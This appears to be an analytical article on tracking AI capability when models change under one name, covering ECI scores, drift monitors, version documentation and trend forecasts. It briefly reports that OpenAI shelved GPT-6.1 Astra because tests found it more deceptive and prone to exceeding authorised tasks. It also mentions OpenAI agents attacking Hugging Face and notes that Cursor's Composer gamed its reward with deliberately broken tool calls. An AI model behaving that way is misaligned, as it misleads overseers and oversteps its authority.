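| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024: 130.0 (fixed) | October 2024: 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7) | +4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025: 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) | May 2025: 143.0 (139.6 to 145.8) | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025: 143.0 (139.6 to 145.8) | June 2025: 145.8 (144.1 to 147.6) | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024: 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) | November 2024: 129.4 (125.0 to 131.2) | +0.6 |

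Only two of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, have intervals that don't overlap, and the gap between Flash's is just 0.1 points. DeepSeek's update is therefore the clearest case of a large improvement under one name. It took 111 days, less time than the frontier would normally need to gain six points.

Two scores can have overlapping intervals even when the difference between them is probably real. If the errors in Gemini 1.5 Pro's two scores are independent, the 90% interval for its gain is roughly 1 to 10 points. The same rough calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro between May and June 2025 gives a range from a 1-point loss to a 6-point gain. Versions of one model probably share some of their error, which would make these intervals narrower.

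Because the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 as an anchor of the ECI scale, all the uncertainty about the October version's gain comes from the October score. That score's interval just includes 130, so these data don't quite rule out that Anthropic's update made no difference to the ECI.

None of DeepSeek's gain appears on a chart of record scores, because the August version was still about seven points below the best model. But someone following the best open models, or deciding whether to use V4 Pro at work, would have seen a big improvement.

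### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer may also give testers different checkpoints under one name. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack to take over a corporate network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. UK AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

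The doubling from three successes to six is only weak evidence of improvement, because each checkpoint had just ten attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

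The success on Cooling Tower also makes a real improvement more likely, but it isn't strong evidence either. Even if the first checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, a gap of three successes would arise by chance 21% of the time.

The shared name misled people. According to Epoch AI, some benchmark results for Mythos Preview came from an early internal checkpoint, and others came from the much stronger April 2026 version that Anthropic gave to its partners. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Epoch AI says that people who claimed Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the earlier version. METR also measured its time horizon for Mythos Preview on an early version.

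The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. Even the gap between 2 and 6 successes would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Epoch AI's judgement that the April version was much stronger therefore needs support from other tests.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

The argument over models that change under one name became public in 2023, when many users of ChatGPT felt that GPT-4 had deteriorated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These were dated versions, so the study measured a disclosed change. Some of GPT-4's results moved a long way in three months:

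| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Code that runs exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 98% | 22% |
| American medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |
| Questions that require several searches, answered through an outside program | 1% | 38% |

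The two rows on code show how much the scoring rule matters. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, probably to display them neatly in a chat window, and the testing site rejected them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version scored higher than the March version. In the last row, formatting counted against the March version instead. In one example from that test, it found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the outside program couldn't read.

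AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 had lost ability. It argued that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular request. The study's first version had also tested 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have got full marks. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. In their view, neither version could really do the task.

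Chen and colleagues' later version of the test has 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March snapshot still scores 84%. That score doesn't show that the March version could test whether a number is prime, because many of the composites can be identified by their last digit. The researchers drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without doing any division. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30, which removes these easy cases, so both sets of results can be correct.

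The criticism of this study is convincing, but its general argument is out of date. AI as Normal Technology predicted that capabilities would stay largely the same after pre-training because fine-tuning would mostly affect behaviour. Since then, developers have raised benchmark scores a lot by post-training alone. DeepSeek's R1, a further-trained version of V3, scores 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. Some of that gain comes from the extra computation R1 uses on each answer, but customers still get a more capable product.

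The ECI doesn't show whether GPT-4 improved or declined between March and June. The June snapshot scores 4.3 points lower, but the intervals overlap widely, and even the calculation that assumes independent errors is consistent with a small gain.

An average score can also understate how much a model has changed. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points between the March and June versions, but 12% of its answers were different. If each changed answer was right in one of the two versions, about 8% of the questions went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. A hospital that had checked the March version on its own cases would have had to check the June version too, even if their overall scores had been the same.

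### Watching for changes that nobody announced

Rerunning benchmarks on served systems is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since developed cheaper methods that check for any change in a model's output without measuring its ability.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some companies let customers see the logarithms of the highest ones. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results for each token. They then compare two periods:

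$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}'_i\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared, and the two *a* terms are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods. Suppose three tokens average −0.2, −2.5 and −4.0 in the first period and −0.4, −2.1 and −4.6 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so *S* is 0.4.

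To find out whether that is more than noise, the program repeatedly mixes the replies from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates *S*. If hardly any random split gives a value as high as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, with changes that ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. They measured how often a changed model gets a higher value than an unchanged one:

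| Method | Correct ordering of changed and unchanged models | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 92% | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer replies | 67% | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. It was also much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions reliably detected a removal only when it reached one weight in 16. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

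The researchers then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one company. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 affected models with open weights. So someone who chooses an open model because its weights are fixed may still get a changing service from the host.

The program reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual range. An average difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the invented example above would not have counted. The total of 37 probably leaves out many smaller changes, and nobody confirmed the ones it includes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that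 it makes changes regularly.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes. At the average rate they would have had about six, so this is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI may keep its snapshots more stable than other companies do, or it may make changes that hardly affect the first token of a reply to the prompt "x".

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, return log probabilities. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a method that needs only ordinary text. Their Stability Monitor makes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours the program takes a new fingerprint and measures its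 distance from the first, again using random splits to judge what noise would produce. It adds up the evidence over time and flags a change when the total passes a set limit.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor by secretly altering a model on their own machine. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and an 8-bit copy of the weights on the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Each change triggered one alarm, and no others followed. This is encouraging, but five kinds of change are too few to estimate how often the monitor would miss a change in practice.

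### Update, fault or chance?

An outsider cannot learn from either method why an endpoint changed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor correctly reported a change in an endpoint at Parasail, a company that hosts open models, but nobody had updated the model. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider.

Employees can also cause faults. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. In its posts, xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Outsiders may be unable to tell an unauthorised change to a system prompt from a planned one, so only the company can say which it was.

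Random variation is easier to recognise, because it also appears when someone tests an unchanged system twice. Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on opinion questions. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and the two June runs on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

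Random variation between runs also limits the changes a benchmark can detect. If 7% of 500 answers switch between right and wrong when an unchanged model is run again, and gains and losses are equally likely, the score will typically move by about 1.2 percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model that scores near 50% gains 2.5 percentage points for each ECI point. The random movement therefore equals about half an ECI point, which is nearly as much as GPT-4o gained in six months.

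Some of the variation comes from the way companies run models. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the calculation for each request. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of chip. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several hosts. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra set off a new alarm. DeepInfra was probably not updating the model every few hours. A mixture of machines or settings seems more likely, in which case the endpoint was always variable and the alarms didn't mark separate events.

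Comparing hosts that serve the same model can narrow down the cause of a change in behaviour. Leshin and colleagues measure how far each host's replies are from those of all the others and divide by the median distance. A host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the group as the typical one. If only one host's replies move away from the rest, the cause is probably its own hardware or settings. If all the hosts' replies change one after another, the hosts are probably installing the same new version. This comparison isn't possible for a closed model that only its developer serves, where a lasting change could come from the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

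A detected change also doesn't show that a model became better or worse. One step of fine-tuning can trigger the log-probability method without changing any benchmark score. The method can also miss a change in capability, since a company could cut a model's inference budget without affecting the first token of its reply. These monitors are best for deciding when to rerun a proper test.

### Can anyone match a test to the system in use?

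The natural solution is for developers to document exactly what they tested and what they serve. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine developers and seven hosts for this information, using 29 questions about public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the developer provides | Developers |
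|---|---|
| A public log of changes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| An identifier documented as fixed | 5 of 9 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind its chat product | 0 of 7 |
| A way for outsiders to match an API reply to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The logs mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine describe changes in how existing models behave (the researchers' text and tally disagree on the number). OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't connect the names, so a reader can't be sure which results apply to that snapshot.

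Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot. But some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some with the safeguards removed. Like an ECI value that combines several settings, such a figure may not describe any system customers can use.

One person did all the scoring for *Silent Updates*, and a colleague checked the evidence. The scores depend on what companies make public, so a low score doesn't mean a developer keeps no internal records. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) comes to the same conclusion from the documents of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 let a reader trace a published safety evaluation to the system in use. The two samples probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence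 than it would be if they covered separate groups of companies.

The second audit also tested some served systems directly. It found differences between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages within a single deployment, and over 30 days of repeated requests. In each case, the documents weren't enough to firmly establish the cause.

Outside testing could fill some of the gap, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, although it has the second-highest total for openness. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for public-interest testing and a duty to disclose changes to components such as system prompts, filters and inference budgets. The EU's compute-based test for a modified model wouldn't cover such changes, because they involve no training.

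Better version records are technically possible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. If a researcher records the hash when testing a model, a customer can later check that the files are identical. The other hosts and developers in the sample offer nothing equivalent.

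## What date does a capability belong to?

A version record can show which model someone tested, but a chart of progress also needs a date for the result. Most trackers use the release date. In 2026, developers used some of their best models internally before release, gave a few partners early access, and withheld at least one model altogether. The same score could therefore go on a chart at several dates.

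### From training to general release

| Event | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February 2026, an early version | Before release, with restricted access at first |
| Evaluation | March, by METR | Early August, by OpenAI |
| Limited access | 7 April, for selected partners | 3 September, for a limited set of organisations |
| General release | None at launch | Planned for the days after 3 September |

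METR added Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, the expected task length grows 1.8-fold over those 73 days, so a result well ahead of the trend in February could be close to it by May.

The launch date isn't right for METR's score either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, but METR tested the early version, so plotting the score on that date would assign an older checkpoint's result to the release of a newer one.

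Developers often keep training after they have a usable version, so the end of training, when the weights are final, may not be the right date for a capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had held back reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra and restarted a large one on 28 August, six days before releasing Astra.

Different skills in a single launch can also have different dates. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In June, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Both belong on a chart at the same date, but most customers didn't get the model's full cyber ability that day.

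The best date depends on the question. The general release date suits a study of what customers can do, while the date of limited access matters to someone defending a network against the model's first users. The date of first internal use is best for studying whether AI speeds up AI research. If Epoch AI recorded that date, where developers disclose it, beside each version's release date, readers could plot capability trends by either date.

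### What a delay does to the trend

Suppose the best internal model improves by *r* points a year and reaches the public after a delay of *d* years. The public score at time *t* is then the internal score from time *t* − *d*, and its slope is

$$\text{public rate} = r\left(1 - \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}\right)$$

The fraction is the change in the delay divided by the time over which it changes. If the delay is constant, the fraction is zero and the public rate equals the internal rate.

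| Delay during the year | Visible gain if internal models gain 14 points |
|---|---|
| Stays at three months | 14 points |
| Grows from zero to three months | 10.5 points |
| Shrinks from three months to zero | 17.5 points |

In the first row, the public line stays 3.5 points below the internal one and rises at the same rate. In the second row, customers see only nine months of progress in twelve months, which looks like a 25% slowdown. If the delay then stays at three months, the public rate returns to 14 points a year, and the public line remains 3.5 points below the internal one.

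A pause in training can look the same as a delayed release from outside the company. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. If a pause stopped all progress for that long, capability would end up about half a point lower than it otherwise would have been. Holding back a finished model for two more weeks would lower the public line by the same amount, but the company's staff might be using the model throughout. OpenAI did some of both. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and test the model further before any release.

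Release delays also affect comparisons between developers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. This lag is the time between public releases, so if closed developers held every model back for an extra month, it would shrink to three months even if open developers progressed no faster.

### The model that didn't come out

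OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond authorised tasks. It had improved in other ways, and was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

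OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* reports that it was available to paying subscribers and through the API from that date, so this launch is easier to date than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

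Some of that improvement may have existed in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the shelved model's base and train it further for later GPT-6 models. The article doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra uses that base. If the model does, a chart would show the whole gain in November even though part of it came earlier.

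Suppose three models score 166 in September, 168 in October and 170 in November. If the developer withholds the October model, the chart shows one 4-point jump instead of two 2-point steps. The November score is the same, but someone looking at the chart in late October would see no progress since September.

OpenAI withheld the model because of how it behaved, not because it was weak. The public record therefore shows the best model a developer was willing to release. If more capable models tend to have more safety problems, the strongest ones are the most likely to be missing from that record.

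### How far ahead are internal models?

For a few models, public evidence gives a minimum delay between internal use or testing and outside access. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners got access. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes evaluations of Astra from the preceding days, at least 27 days before the model's release. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances 1.6 points in 42 days and 1.0 points in 27 days.

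The capability gap at a given moment can be larger than the delay suggests. On 1 September, OpenAI officials said Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Epoch AI later scored Astra about 4 points above Sol, but only about 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. These figures describe the gap just before a launch, when a company's unreleased model is likely to be furthest ahead of its public one.

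More models were in development behind these. Mint reports that the model involved in OpenAI's security incident of 20 September was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "rapid progress in our internal research" but gives no score that outsiders could chart. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it called the model its first external deployment at the High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier.

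METR's access to unreleased Anthropic models is still the best outside evidence on the delay before release, but it covers only one company. A delay of a month or more is well supported for some leading models. A change in the typical delay would distort the slope of the capability trend, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it grew or shrank during 2026.

### Products with no clear release

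Some products don't have a release date for each improvement. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on how customers use them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. They say most other companies only give users new models in named releases every few months.

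In a simplified version of the training, Tab earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets zero if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The product became less distracting, but judging it by acceptance rate alone would greatly overstate the increase in useful code.

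Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs its own tests on the new checkpoint and deploys it if no results are significantly worse. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could deploy about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If Composer improved as fast as the frontier, each checkpoint would add 0.008 ECI points, far too little for any benchmark to detect.

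Checking a model before each deployment doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases, but a benchmark might give different results before and after such a correction.

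ChatGPT has also had a component that changes over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model and is continuously trained on signals such as users switching models. Suppose the fast model answers 50% of questions correctly and the reasoning model 80%. If the router sends a random 30% of questions to the reasoning model, the system scores 59%. If that share rises to 40%, the system scores 62%, although neither model's weights have changed.

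### Why one score per name fails

A single score for a continuously changing product applies to the checkpoint that someone tested. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. If Cursor retrains that model the way it retrained earlier versions, the ranking could be out of date within a day, even if the change is usually small.

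Scoring a product only at launch assigns the gains it makes between launches to the wrong date. Suppose it improves by half a point a month for six months, and then a new version adds one more point. A chart of launch scores would show a 4-point jump on the new version's release date, even though 3 of those points came from updates customers already had.

The shared name can hide other differences. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two sound studies don't automatically support a combined conclusion. Their object, population, conditions, outcome and period must match, or the researcher needs separate evidence to connect them. A January benchmark of Composer's weights and a July study of programmers using Cursor could differ in all five.

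### A repeated test with a frozen control

A better design is to test the live product at fixed intervals, such as every two weeks, and to run a frozen open-weight model beside it to show whether the test itself has changed. Even developers have this problem. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI acknowledges drift in both user traffic and its own evaluation pipeline.

Suppose the live product rises from 60% to 68% while the frozen model rises from 50% to 52%. The frozen model's weights have not changed, so the test has probably become easier or the grading more generous. Subtracting the frozen model's 2-point gain from the product's 8-point gain leaves 6 points. This subtraction works best when both systems score near the middle of the scale and the change in the test affects them equally.

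Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Kimi K2.5 is a convenient control. The tester should store its weights and run them on the same machine and software each time, not through an outside host.

Reusing some questions makes changes easier to detect. If a product scores 60% on 500 questions and 63% on a different 500, the difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If both rounds use the same questions and 12% of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

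The tester also needs to record the date, model identifier, prompt, tools, inference budget and grading program for every run, and keep the answers, as published corrections show. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a report that described a grading change that had not yet been applied to the runs behind its scores. OpenAI revised health scores after a misconfigured test, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a tracker shouldn't assign those scores to the original launch dates.

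### Splitting a gain into three parts

Even a well-measured gain can come from new weights, a better scaffold or a larger inference budget. To separate them, the tester runs every combination of old and new. This invented example has eight:

| Weights | Scaffold | Inference budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 50% |
| New | Old | Old | 56% |
| Old | New | Old | 54% |
| Old | Old | New | 55% |
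| New | New | Old | 61% |
| New | Old | New | 62% |
| Old | New | New | 60% |
| New | New | New | 68% |

The total gain is 18 points. Changing one part of the old system at a time adds 6, 4 and 5 points, for a total of 15. The other 3 points come from how the parts work together, since a better model may make better use of extra tools or time.

The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to contribute. New weights add 6 points if they come first and 8 if they come last. Averaging over all six orders gives 7 points for the weights, 5 for the scaffold and 6 for the inference budget, which add up to 18. Economists call this average the Shapley value. With a separate set of 500 questions for each configuration, the 2-point difference between weights and scaffold would have a standard error of about 2.2, so the test couldn't reliably rank the two.

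Outsiders can sometimes vary the inference budget while keeping the model fixed. GPT-5 Pro is a setting of GPT-5's thinking model that uses parallel computation, and it scored 0.3 ECI points higher than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which NeuronFeed reports runs the same weights as GPT-5.5, scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5. Extra computation may help more in the newer generation, but the uncertainty in the GPT-5.5 scores is about as large as the gap.

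Varying the weights is harder because it requires access to the old ones. A researcher can do it with dated snapshots until the developer retires them. For a product like Composer, Cursor would have to keep checkpoints, perhaps one a month, and let testers use them.

### Drift-audit records

The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes a smaller requirement for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Authors whose main claims depend on a model served by another company would submit a drift-audit record containing a few short tests of behaviour that should stay the same, machine-readable details of the original run, and a script to repeat the tests. The tests might check that the model still returns data in the required format, calls a tool correctly or refuses a particular request.

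The proposal's cost depends on the number and length of the tests, but it can be small. Suppose a record has 50 tests, each run ten times, with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per run. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices in OpenAI's announcement, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, each repeat of the full set would cost $14, and monthly repeats would cost $168 a year. A benchmark of 500 tasks that each produced 50,000 output tokens would cost $1,000 for the output alone each time it was run.

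The cheap version also measures less, since a model could lose much of its mathematical ability and still format every answer correctly. The record would help researchers find out why a result no longer reproduces, but they couldn't use it to update the capability score. The record also becomes useless for new runs once the company withdraws the model. The paper therefore also calls for developers to version their models' behaviour and publish machine-readable change logs.

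Publishing every change would overwhelm users of a product that changes several times a day. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes thresholds, so that users are told about a change only when it could affect how far they should rely on the system. The paper also describes the American approach to medical software that learns, in which the maker specifies in advance which changes it expects and how it will test them. Cursor could similarly commit to a public test whenever the combined changes since the last test exceeded a set limit.

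### When the test becomes training data

Repeating a test on a product that learns from its users can change the product. Suppose a test has 500 tasks that use 20,000 tokens each, and each Composer training cycle uses 2 billion tokens. The test would supply 0.5% of the data for a cycle that included it. A fortnightly test would appear in only about one cycle in 67, so one round would probably have little effect, but repeated exposure to the same tasks could add up.

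The training signal might not reward correct answers. Cursor measures whether a model's edits remain in the user's code. If a test program deletes each project after grading it, the system might treat good edits as rejected. Testers should use an account excluded from training wherever the company offers one.

Fresh questions can also help check whether a higher score comes from familiarity with the test. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might already have seen material from ExploitBench, so it built a new test from 20 software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. When a test is repeated, the frozen model can help match old and new questions for difficulty. Suppose it scores 50% on both sets in every round, while the live product rises from 60% to 72% on the repeated questions but only to 66% on fresh ones. About half of the 12-point gain then probably comes from familiarity with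 the test.

A question is no longer fresh once a tester has sent it. Using 100 new questions every fortnight would take 2,600 a year. A practical compromise is to repeat a small set in every round and save most of the fresh questions for a few larger checks.

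## How well do fitted trends predict the next release?

A trend line fitted to past record scores can be checked against models released later. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models uses 13 records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and extends to 1 January 2027.

Epoch AI's trend line predicts what a new record model would score if one came out on a given day. For 31 August 2026, it gives 165.2, almost three points above the best public score at the time, which was still Fable 5's 162.5. No new record model came out that day, so the gap doesn't show that the line was too high.

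### Three forecasts from one line

| Forecast | Example | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Next record score | If a model sets a record on 31 August, what will it score? | The line, and how far records scatter around it |
| Best public score | What will the highest score be on 31 August? | The same, plus the waiting times between records |
| Crossing date | When will a model first score 170? | The same, plus the waiting times between records |

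The 12 waits between the 13 records averaged 53 days. The shortest was 16 days, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, and the longest was 104 days, from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the 12 were longer than the 83 days from 9 June to 31 August. If the next wait resembled past ones, Fable 5 had about a one-in-six chance of still holding the record at the end of August.

The waits between records also leave the best public score below the trend line on most days. A randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long wait than a short one, so the latest record was 32 days old on average over this period, rather than the 26.5 days it would have been if every wait had lasted 53 days. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 1.2 points rather than 1.0.

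The date when a model first scores above 170 is harder to predict. The fitted line reaches 170 on 2 January 2027, but a model well above the line could cross months earlier, and a long gap between releases could delay the crossing. Each new record also adds a chance to cross. If three records each had an independent 10% chance of scoring above 170, the chance that at least one did would be 27%. A forecaster therefore has to simulate the dates of future releases as well as their scores, and the forecast can still be wrong if a developer delays or shelves a model.

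### How Epoch AI calculates its interval

Epoch AI surrounds the line with a 90% prediction interval for the next record score. It starts with 500 bootstrap samples, which are alternative sets of ECI scores made by randomly resampling the underlying data. In each sample, a program fits a new line through the record models and measures how far they scatter around it. It then combines the 500 results:

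$$F(y \mid t) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500} F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{y - a_d - b_d t}{s_d}\right)$$

*F*(*y* | *t*) is the probability that a record model released on date *t* scores *y* or less. For sample *d*, *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line, and *s* is the standard deviation of the records around it. The function on the right is the Student *t* distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but makes extreme values more likely when there are few data points. Its shape depends on ν, the number of records minus two. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution.

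For 3 September 2026, the line is at 165.3, with an interval of 162.0 to 170.8. That interval is about twice as wide as the 163.2 to 167.4 range from scatter around the published line alone. The refits widen it because errors in the scores can change the line's slope, and a small change in slope shifts the prediction more the further the line extends past its data.

On 3 September, the interval's lower end is half a point below Fable 5's score, so it includes scores too low to set a new record. The interval may still be slightly too narrow, because thirteen records can't determine the trend line exactly, even if every score is perfect. The textbook correction for this would increase the scatter term by about 17% on that date. The formula also assumes that the same straight line continues, so the interval does not include the risk of a new trend break.

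### Checking the line against later models

None of the following models influenced the line:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Line | 90% interval | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 165.2 | 161.9 to 170.7 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 166 or 167, depending on the edition |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Early November | 167.7 | 164.2 to 173.7 | 173.4 |

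The values for Fable 5.2 use 5 November as the date. Its score comes from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which also gives 169.8 for Google's second-placed Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 came out soon after Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Carbon therefore probably set a record too, and its score is inside the interval for any date that autumn.

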